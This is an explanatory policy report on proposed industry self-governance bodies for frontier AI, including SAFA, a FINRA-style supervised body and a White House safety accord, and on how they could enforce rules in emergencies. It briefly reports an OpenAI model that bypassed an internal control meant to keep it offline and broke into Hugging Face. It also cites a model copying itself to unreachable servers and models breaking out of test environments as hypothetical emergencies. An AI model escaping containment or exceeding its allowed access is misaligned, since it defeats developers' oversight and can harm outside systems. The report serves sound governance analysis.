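# Industry Self-Governance Bodies for AI: Their Legal Force and Their Capacity to Respond to Extreme Events

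## Industry bodies for AI and what is asked of them

An industry self-governance body is a private organization through which the companies in one industry write rules for their own conduct. If it also enforces those rules on its members, it is a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Stockbrokers and electricity companies in the United States have worked under SROs for years. In 2026, AI companies, US officials and legal scholars proposed similar bodies for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that develop them.

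The proposals differ most on whether government should back the private body. In July 2026, the US Treasury Secretary was promoting a version that would report to a federal agency. By the end of September, three of the largest developers were planning a body with no government oversight, and six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House that has no penalty for breaking it. It is unclear for all of these plans whether the body's rules could legally bind anyone, and whether it could act in an extreme emergency as fast as a government agency and with as much backing.

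### Four kinds of body

People in this debate use "standards body", "self-regulator" and "watchdog" almost interchangeably, which hides large differences in power.

The loosest arrangement is a voluntary industry body, which has no statutory powers and which companies may join or leave freely. The main example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023, shortly after making safety commitments to the Biden White House. Its aims included advancing safety research, developing best practices for frontier models, and sharing information with lawmakers, academics and civil society, according to *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, a note from that time by the law firm Akin. The Forum can protest or, at most, expel a member that disregards its recommended practices.

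Technical standards bodies write specifications that others can choose to adopt. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do this through committees of experts from many countries. In 2023 they jointly published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company can pay an outside certifier to confirm that it follows the standard, but ISO and the IEC don't inspect companies or punish those that ignore it. Such a standard can become binding through other parties, for example when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a law.

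The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), by contrast, is a supervised industry body, or self-regulatory organization (SRO). Its rules bind by statute, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. The industry funds FINRA, which is not technically part of the US government. FINRA takes its authority from the SEC, which "essentially farms out oversight" to it, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Claims Journal. An ordinary brokerage firm cannot escape FINRA's rules by resigning and carrying on as before.

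An administrative agency is a government body that a statute authorises to make rules, investigate, issue orders or impose penalties. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, can refuse to certify an aircraft, order airlines to inspect or ground a fleet, and fine those who disobey. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models but has no power to order a developer to withdraw one.

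### Legal force and the work of an emergency

A rule has legal force if a court or agency will impose a consequence on whoever breaks it. This doesn't depend on who wrote the rule. FINRA is a private body whose rules have legal force, while a document signed at an event hosted by a president may have none. Companies also obey many rules that have no legal force, because customers expect it or because they fear what will happen if they don't. Those motives are weakest when obeying is very expensive, as it may be in an emergency.

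In this report, extreme events are AI-related emergencies that could cause mass casualties, cripple critical systems or escape the developer's control. Examples include a model that helps someone build a pathogen, an AI-run attack that takes down a power grid, and a model that copies itself onto servers its developer cannot reach. An event can qualify before anyone has been hurt, so responders will often have to act on forecasts, some of which will be wrong.

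Responding to an extreme event involves five tasks: detecting it, deciding what to do, compelling others to act, supplying resources and restoring normal operations. A body may be good at one task and useless at another.

Detecting an event requires someone to notice a problem and tell a person who can act. In frontier AI, most of the evidence is on the developer's servers, in records of what the model did. Outsiders learn of a problem only if the developer reports it, they already have access, or a victim complains. Companies therefore have an advantage over any government office in detecting events, provided they look for problems and report what they find.

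Deciding means judging how bad the situation is and choosing a measure. This takes technical skill and someone with standing authority to choose, at any hour and on little evidence if necessary. This is difficult for a committee of rival companies, because a proposed measure may cost one member a lot of money and help another.

Compelling a company means making it do something it does not want to do, such as switching off a model, cutting off a customer or handing over records. This is the task where legal force matters most. Membership also matters, because the members' agreement does not cover a dangerous model that belongs to a firm that never joined, or a copy that an outsider is running on rented computers.

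Supplying resources means finding the money, engineers and computing power for the response and, in a severe case, resources that no AI company has, such as hospital beds, vaccine stocks and police. Restoring means getting damaged systems working again, fixing the flaw that allowed the event, deciding when the model may run again, and compensating the victims.

All these tasks can be measured by response time, which is the time from the first credible alarm to an action that the parties concerned must obey or do obey. Voluntary compliance counts, in fairness to voluntary bodies. If every developer switches off a model within an hour because a trade group asked, the response time is one hour, whether or not the law required it. Even an agency with sweeping powers scores badly if it takes a month to use them.

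### From the June order to the stalled draft

Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published a proposal in April 2026, and AI companies issued their own policy frameworks in June. The US government's first move that summer was an order on AI innovation and security, a much lighter step than creating a new regulator. President Donald Trump signed it on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order directed agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with private companies on AI security.

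In an executive order, Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before they release it (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Companies may decline. National security agencies could get an early look at the models with the strongest hacking abilities, but they gain no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

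Officials worked out the details in a framework but did not publish it. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met its deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

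Conner nonetheless called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The arrangement is voluntary, and the government's order gives it no power to hold up a release, but the term is easier to understand given that in June the government used other means to get companies to disable or change their models. Officials imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies objected that the measures were out of proportion to the safety problems officials had found, Claims Journal reported.

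Silicon Valley executives complained that all this was ad hoc, and the idea of a standing body gained support. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA. Industry would pay most of the cost, and the federal government would oversee it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who rarely agree, all praised the plan.

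Less than a week later, news emerged of a similar plan inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet done so. Part of the plan's appeal, according to Claims Journal, was that it offered banks protection from AI-driven hacking and AI companies predictable treatment. Both industries would help set the standards. Open questions included how to fund the regulator, which tests it would run, and what the SEC would do about AI companies that were not then listed on any stock exchange.

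Bessent's plan went no further, at least in public. At some point the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private AI body, but the draft stalled. There are two explanations, both based on anonymous sources. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. In a Chinese summary of the same original reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations could easily be true. It is unclear whether the draft order was a later form of Bessent's plan. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

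### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

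The name and the plan became public on 24 September 2026. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies intended to create the body on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies' joint work is on the record, but the name, the timetable and nearly everything below come from unnamed people familiar with the talks. No launch had been reported by early December 2026, but the target dates had not yet passed.

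According to 李, SAFA's four main jobs would be to support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents, turn each lab's existing promises into concrete practice, and certify independent auditors. 金融界, a Chinese financial news site, reports in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) that the emphasis is on testing and audit over general ethical principles. Almost all of this work falls under detection, one of the five tasks of an emergency. Incident reports could alert more people sooner, and testing might catch a dangerous ability before release. The published plans do not specify who would decide on a shutdown or pay for a response.

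The largest gap is in SAFA's power to compel companies. The companies took FINRA as their model, but SAFA's enforcement powers "have not been set out", as Stan puts it. FINRA can discipline a broker because it has the backing of a statute and the SEC. SAFA would have no such backing. On present plans, it would be a voluntary industry body with FINRA's range of functions. It would still go further than the Frontier Model Forum if it tested models itself, which the working group has been debating. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex models and want to add further tests. They have not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

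Membership is just as unsettled. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so its founders would in effect decide which models count as frontier AI. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably fall outside the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. It is unclear how the standards could apply to a company that never joined while SAFA has no statute.

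Rivals also worry that SAFA's founders will write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs on 13 September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body to answer public concern. The Forum had already been working on frontier safety and industry standards for three years by then, and three of its four founders are the companies now planning SAFA.

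The working group has been considering people from outside the labs for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden; and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The companies reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, about the top job, but others on the list had not been contacted.

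### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the SAFA story broke, Trump and six companies produced the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump now prefers to AI. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. Zuckerberg and Huang signed although their opposition had reportedly helped to block the public-private body. Microsoft, a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

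The text fills about a page. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
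2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

This is a sensible design for a company that wants to catch its own mistakes, but every layer is either inside the company or works for it, since the developer appoints the external auditor. The reports go no further than the company's own board, and the accord gives neither the government nor the other signatories a right to see them. Its explicit premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Several of the measures were already in place at the six companies, Deutscher notes, and they had not always worked. The OpenAI model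 that broke into Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI software, had first bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before that break-in.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", which is accurate, but it has no legal force in itself. It creates no new regulatory requirements, names no enforcer and sets no penalty. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump suggested that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would "nab" people who misuse frontier models, but those agencies pursue crimes and foreign threats and do not normally check whether a developer has an audit committee. He did not mention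 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. It is unclear how those meetings would relate to SAFA, whose three founders all signed. The signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) observes that this keeps open the possibility of a tougher federal regime.

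People in the room disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" and treated the matter as largely settled. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes the accord as in many ways a positive step toward a self-regulation standard that leaves other questions of frontier AI governance unanswered. Congress was in no position to answer them that week. Trump opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress and "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force.

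## The case for an industry body supervised by government

Supporters of a supervised industry body want Congress to provide a statute and an enforcer, which SAFA and the White House accord lack. Every frontier developer would have to join a private organization and follow its rules. A federal agency would approve the rules and act itself if the organization failed to act.

### Why supporters want a private body

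*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, April 2026) made an early and detailed case for an industry body supervised by government. Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, begins with competitive pressure. A developer that spends longer on safety tests releases its model later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who would have funded the next one. Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors pressed ahead, and OpenAI cut its testing time. An agreement among rivals to be more careful might break antitrust law. If Congress makes membership in the body compulsory, every developer faces the same rules and the coordination is legal.

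Any regulator with binding rules could achieve that much, but Thomas prefers a private one for practical reasons, beginning with expertise. Much of what a regulator needs to know about training and testing is proprietary or known only to insiders, and government salaries and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret it. By July 2026, Thomas was estimating in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which a private body could pay but the civil service could not. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) makes the same argument for what the company calls a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), whose employees could also hold security clearances. Supporters also expect a private body to write rules faster than an agency and to have steadier funding, since industry would pay for it and Congress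 would not have to vote the money each year.

Another argument is that the president would have less control over an industry body than over an agency. Since the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas sees little point in looking for an independent agency. The president cannot remove the directors of a private nonprofit. Thomas would give them staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove its members. The protection is partial, because the president would control the supervising agency, which could still reject the body's rules.

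Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedom in hiring, funding from industry fees and quicker procedures. But Thomas argues that in practice Congress has never given all of these advantages to one agency, while it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organizations. Some agencies do already have part of this freedom; the Federal Reserve, for instance, funds itself and sets its own pay.

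### The Google, Hassabis and Treasury versions

Google's FARO would begin modestly, with each frontier developer publishing its own safety framework, including a plan for responding to critical incidents. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest that it had followed the framework. Outside auditors would check this once a year and report to the FARO in confidence, after giving the company a chance to fix what they found. Audits against common technical standards would begin once such standards existed.

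It isn't clear how binding Google wants this to be. The white paper compares the FARO with bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", but Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker (2026), calls the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. The comparisons are also loose, since they include the American Medical Association, which doctors don't have to join to practise.

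Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, puts testing first. Developers would share a frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release, so it could test for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own, which developers could not see in advance. Two of its powers bear directly on emergencies. Developers would work with it to fix critical flaws found after release, and it could coordinate a slowdown among them "if deemed necessary". According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis imagines a mostly independent board that includes winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Thomas would prefer governors with the temperament of an activist investor.

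The Treasury-backed plan is the least well known of these proposals because the administration never published it. Claims Journal reported that officials sped up work on it in July after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones and set off a fall in AI shares. The draft executive order, which later stalled, called for a self-regulatory organization for companies with state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like a licensing regime, thought Hassabis's version had merit and preferred it to direct federal regulation.

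### How FINRA's rules come to bind

All these plans borrow from FINRA, which the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires brokers to join. A company that wants to list its shares can choose between the rulebooks of the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, but Thomas points out that FINRA's more than 3,000 member firms have no such choice.

FINRA drafts its own rules. It usually publishes a draft for comment in a Regulatory Notice, although it may skip this step for technical or minor changes, according to FINRA's *The "What to Expect" Webcast Series*. Silver Law's *Development of new FINRA Rules* puts the usual comment period at one to two months. FINRA then files the rule with the SEC and posts it on its website within two business days.

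At this point the rule is not yet binding. Under section 19 of the act, in the U.S. Code (2010), a rule change takes effect only if the SEC approves it or the act otherwise permits it. The SEC publishes the proposal and then has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open proceedings on whether to reject it. It can take up to 45 more days if it publishes its reasons or FINRA consents. Any hearing must end within 180 days of publication. According to FINRA, the SEC generally has at most 240 days to decide. After approval, FINRA announces when the rule will apply, for example 30 days later.

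If FINRA designates a rule change as "non-controversial", the change formally takes effect when the SEC receives it, although it normally cannot operate for 30 days unless the SEC shortens the wait. The SEC has 60 days in which to suspend it. FINRA used this route on 2 June 2025 for a rule that puts certain expulsions and other FINRA actions on hold. The change had formally been in effect for nine days when the SEC (2025) requested public comment on 11 June.

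Once a rule applies, FINRA examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, order it to compensate customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA. Under the Exchange Act, it then has 30 days to ask the SEC for review, and 60 days after the SEC's order to petition a federal court of appeals.

FINRA has not always used these powers vigorously. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to put a public "restricted" label on high-risk firms. It labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

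### Thomas's design for frontier AI

Thomas keeps most of this structure and adapts it to an industry with perhaps a dozen members. Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the individual calculations that make up training, would have to join. Only a handful of models reach that threshold. The amount of computation used in training is a crude measure of danger, and both Thomas and Google want to replace it with a test of what a model can do. Google would let either the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, write that test. Hassabis would leave it to the industry body. Thomas wants the supervisor to control it, because existing members could otherwise set the membership threshold to their own advantage.

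Thomas considers existing agencies for the role of supervisor and mostly rejects them. The SEC has the most experience with self-regulatory organizations, but it lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon. Thomas would take CAISI's model testing and interagency work out of NIST, which is not a regulator, and build a supervising agency around them inside the Commerce Department. CAISI is currently a weak base for a new agency. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports a belief that CAISI had lost influence in fights within the administration.

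The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Member companies would elect the industry governors, whereas Thomas's April version gave each firm a seat. An independent candidate would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, but this rule would also let the industry governors block any candidate they find too strict.

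The board might write one set of rules and then stop. Thomas would therefore let the supervisor request a rule on a given subject by a statutory deadline, and impose its own if the industry's draft was late or inadequate. This would combine powers that two US regulators already hold. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order NERC, the private body for the power grid, to propose a standard on a specific matter, but according to Thomas it cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the bodies it supervises. To stop a politicised supervisor from taking over the drafting, the statute would limit the subjects the supervisor could address and require public comment, stated reasons and judicial review.

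Enforcement staff, separate from the people who design the tests, would audit developers from data selection through to monitoring after release. Even models used only within a company would have to pass safety evaluations. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who would sit on a joint committee that could warn the board directly about new risks. The officers might also need a licence from the body to sign off on evaluations, and they could lose it if they approved a test they knew to be poor.

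Thomas expects this body to enforce its rules more readily than FINRA's critics would predict. Members want their rivals scrutinised, the statute would oblige the body to act, and the supervisor could punish it for neglect or take the case itself. In Thomas's April version, the industry body would suspend a dangerous model and impose fines. In the July version, it would conduct examinations and impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests, while the supervisor would reserve its resources for violations that call for a substantial fine or for suspending a model after release. In an emergency, a government agency would therefore probably be the one to switch off a model in use.

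A levy on computing providers would fund the body, and the providers would pass the cost on to their customers. The levy replaced the fees on AI labs in Thomas's April version. It would also raise money from the use of foreign and open-weight models on American servers, and reduce any one developer's influence over the budget. Some influence would remain, because Google is both a frontier developer and one of the largest cloud providers.

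Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote or a board seat. Thomas doubts that Congress would let a Chinese company vote on American rules or test the hacking abilities of an American model. Cloud hosts, resellers and companies that build products on a foreign model could offer it only after the body had certified the US version. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate because their developers have no reason to cooperate. For these models, the supervisor would keep a registry of cleared models and test them at public expense. A company that deployed one would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards.

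Thomas admits that a determined user will get around the rules, and that they would reach businesses better than individuals. Businesses account for most of the use and, in Thomas's view, much of the risk. Reaching businesses is less reassuring for extreme events, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can download a model and run it privately.

### One rule from draft to fine

Suppose the body wanted developers to report within 24 hours whenever a model broke out of its test environment. No proposal contains this exact rule, but if Congress copied the FINRA timetable, the main steps would take roughly as long as this:

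| Step | Quicker case | Slowest case |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment on the draft | 30 days | 60 days |
| From filing to publication | about 10 days | about 10 days |
| Supervisor's decision | 45 days | 240 days |
| Notice before the rule applies | 30 days | 30 days |
| Total | about 115 days | about 340 days |

The staff would need additional time to write the draft. The 10 days are an estimate from the June 2025 filing. The supervisor could also decide in less than 45 days, but it would have to wait for public comments. The public had 21 days to comment on a July 2024 filing listed on the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page.

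A new duty like this one probably couldn't use the immediate route, which Thomas reserves for minor changes such as updates to test benchmarks and evaluation protocols. Once the rule existed, the body might use that route to adjust the reporting form or clarify what counts as a test environment. The change could take effect on the day of filing, though the supervisor could suspend it later.

Now suppose a developer's model breaks out and the company keeps quiet for three weeks. Examiners find the event in its records, and the company disputes their finding. Under Thomas's July design, the two sides would first try to reach a settlement aimed at fixing the problem. If that failed, the body would hold a formal hearing, and the company could appeal to the board, the supervisor and a federal court. With the Exchange Act's time limits, it would have 30 days to appeal to the supervisor and 60 days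 after the supervisor's decision to go to court. Nothing in the design limits how long the investigation, the hearing or the court case may last, so a contested fine could easily take longer than the rule did.

The duty itself is the part of this arrangement that would help in an emergency. A developer that obeyed it would raise the alarm within a day, because the rule would already be in place and nobody would have to spend months writing it after the alarm.

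### A voluntary start or a statute

Hassabis would start the body with voluntary reviews rather than wait for Congress. Once its tests had proved "effective and robust", a rule that frontier models must pass them before deployment in the United States "could quickly follow". He told Axios that the body should ideally be running before the end of 2026. The voluntary start made the plan attractive to an administration that had said it did not want a licensing regime. But Hassabis gives no date for making the tests mandatory and does not say who would decide that they are good enough. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start and asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

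Thomas considers a statute essential. Only Congress can compel companies to join, make the body's rules binding, turn CAISI into a full supervisor and create an antitrust exception for safety work. The exception matters for Hassabis's plan because an agreement among rival companies to slow down could attract an antitrust suit.

Thomas nevertheless thinks some of the work can begin without Congress. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The group would write testing guidelines and CAISI would approve them. Federal agencies would then buy AI only from companies that followed the guidelines, though a company that wanted no government contracts could ignore the arrangement.

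The securities industry moved slowly from voluntary to compulsory membership. Congress authorised FINRA's predecessor in 1938. It did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983, according to *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by Joseph Hoefer, chief AI officer at a lobbying firm. Hoefer takes this history as support for starting voluntarily and learning what works. It also suggests that a voluntary phase can last for decades if nobody sets an end date. During that phase, a developer could refuse to take part in a slowdown without breaking any of the body's rules.

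### Objections to the design

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept the FINRA form as reasonable but have doubts about money, secrecy and measurement. They compare evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They add that an independent majority on the board may not be enough, because the interests of its public members can shift over time.

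They would therefore let only money from outside the AI industry pay for writing the standards. Industry would fund shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions such as the RAND Corporation would run the evaluations. Thomas's compute levy partly addresses the worry about funding, but under their rule it could not pay for writing the standards because it comes from the AI industry. Outside money would have to come from donors or Congress, and unstable appropriations are one reason supporters want a private body.

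A body with early access to every frontier model would face a secrecy problem that FINRA never had, because it would learn things of military value and become a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues want rules in place before the first classified finding, so that the public gets a rating, the developer gets the details and only cleared officials see the dangerous capabilities. They also want companies to commit to several years of access, including to unreleased models, whereas at present a company can grant or refuse access for each release. Thomas would require access by law, with compulsory examinations and tests for internal models.

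The objection about measurement is the hardest to answer with institutional design. Nobody has a settled method for testing a frontier model. Benchmarks become too easy, results contain errors that testers don't report, and a model can change after it passes. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, and would describe early test results as provisional. Google would similarly start with audits of procedure. The objection applies more strongly to Hassabis's mandatory stage, which would make permission to sell a model depend on a test result.

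A Cato Institute commentary objects to letting one AI body set standards, investigate, judge and punish. In 1934 the stock exchanges governed themselves, and William O. Douglas, a later SEC chairman, described government as keeping a loaded shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation then failed often enough that Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, and the agency increasingly shaped the rules itself. Cato expects the same to happen with AI, partly because the Constitution requires closer supervision as a private body's powers grow. The resulting approvals and appeals would slow the body down, removing the speed that justified making it private.

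Thomas would limit the supervisor's power to rewrite rules, and Hoefer would let any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, but neither measure removes the tension. Thomas's July design already gives the supervisor a say in every rule and a leading role in the heaviest penalties, so it is closer to Cato's position than the shared FINRA label would lead one to expect.

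Cato proposes several small bodies, each under an agency that knows the field. A body for hacking risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. Private experts would test and audit models, but an agency would either make any decision to suspend a model or promptly review it before it took effect, under statutory deadlines. Specialists might well spot problems in their own field sooner, but a single model can be dangerous in several fields at once, and Thomas has found committees of several agencies cumbersome. Cato would have CAISI set common thresholds and keep the agencies informed, but would not put anyone in charge of a response involving more than one agency.

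## The case for a voluntary industry body, and how its rules can become enforceable

A voluntary industry body can start work as soon as its members sign an agreement. Supporters accept that no statute will back its rules, at least at first, and think an early start is worth that drawback. Other parts of US law can make the rules partly enforceable. Courts enforce contracts and punish deception, the government can attach conditions to what it buys, and three states have passed laws that build on the safety frameworks AI companies write for themselves.

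### Why start without Congress

*Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article from George Washington University's law school, begins by arguing that the alternatives to an industry body are weak. Congress is slow and factional, AI policy changes with each president, and the states are producing a patchwork of laws. Agencies can still write rules, but the Supreme Court has made those rules easier to challenge in court. In 2024 it held that a company can challenge an old regulation within six years of first being harmed by it, that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks fines for fraud. A new AI regulator would face the same difficulties.

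According to the article, self-regulation is therefore likely to be a primary mechanism of US AI governance in the near term. Unlike a normal trade group, the strictest organizations it describes have an enforceable rulebook, audit their members, and punish violators by withdrawing membership, certification or market access. Federal buyers could reinforce the rules by tying purchases to benchmarks, and Congress could later put the rules into a statute that overrides conflicting state laws. The article also argues that credible self-regulation can be economically rational for frontier developers. One plausible reason is that they share a reputation, so a disaster at one company could bring heavy regulation on all of them.

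In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, shares Thomas's worry that the president can now control almost any agency. Gadinis extends that worry to the supervised industry body, because it would report to an official whom the president can fire, and proposes a voluntary body that builds on what companies already do. Microsoft's internal reviewers of sensitive uses have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. METR had a month in spring 2026 to examine unreleased models at four labs. In April, Anthropic decided that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and limited it to a few cybersecurity partners.

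The companies cannot supply independent proof that they followed their own procedures. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to check its chief executive, and Gadinis writes that it "dissolved on contact with him". California has "registered the inspectors", but they have no common standard to inspect against. Gadinis wants a written standard and a corps of auditors, as in accounting. In 1973 professional bodies founded the International Accounting Standards Committee, which remained a club for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise its rules until the committee changed. In 2001 the committee's successor became independent of the industry that paid for it, with full-time members who had given up their ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has held a veto only over who sits on the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

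This history supports Gadinis's argument about independence, but it is weaker evidence that a statute is unnecessary. The club reformed because a government agency withheld something the club wanted. Its standards bind companies because governments require companies to follow them, just as US securities law requires listed companies to file audited accounts. An AI standard that no law required companies to follow would be closer to the club as it was in 1973. Internal controls have also failed more often than Gadinis's examples suggest, most visibly when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

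Londono gave the White House accord a qualified welcome, which fits Cato's objection to concentrating powers in one AI body. The accord gives nobody the power to write binding rules, investigate or punish, so a signatory could simply stop complying.

Suppose SAFA adopted the rule from the earlier example that gives developers 24 hours to report a model that breaks out of its test environment, and one member did not report a breakout for three weeks. Anyone who wanted to punish the company would need a legal basis other than SAFA's rule.

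### Contracts and expulsion

The most obvious basis is the membership agreement, a contract that SAFA could sue the member for breaking. SAFA would have to prove the agreement, the missed report and any loss for which it wanted compensation. A late report that harmed nobody causes little loss, so the agreement would probably set the damages in advance. Courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, and refuse if its purpose is to punish. That makes it difficult to write an enforceable contractual fine large enough to deter Google.

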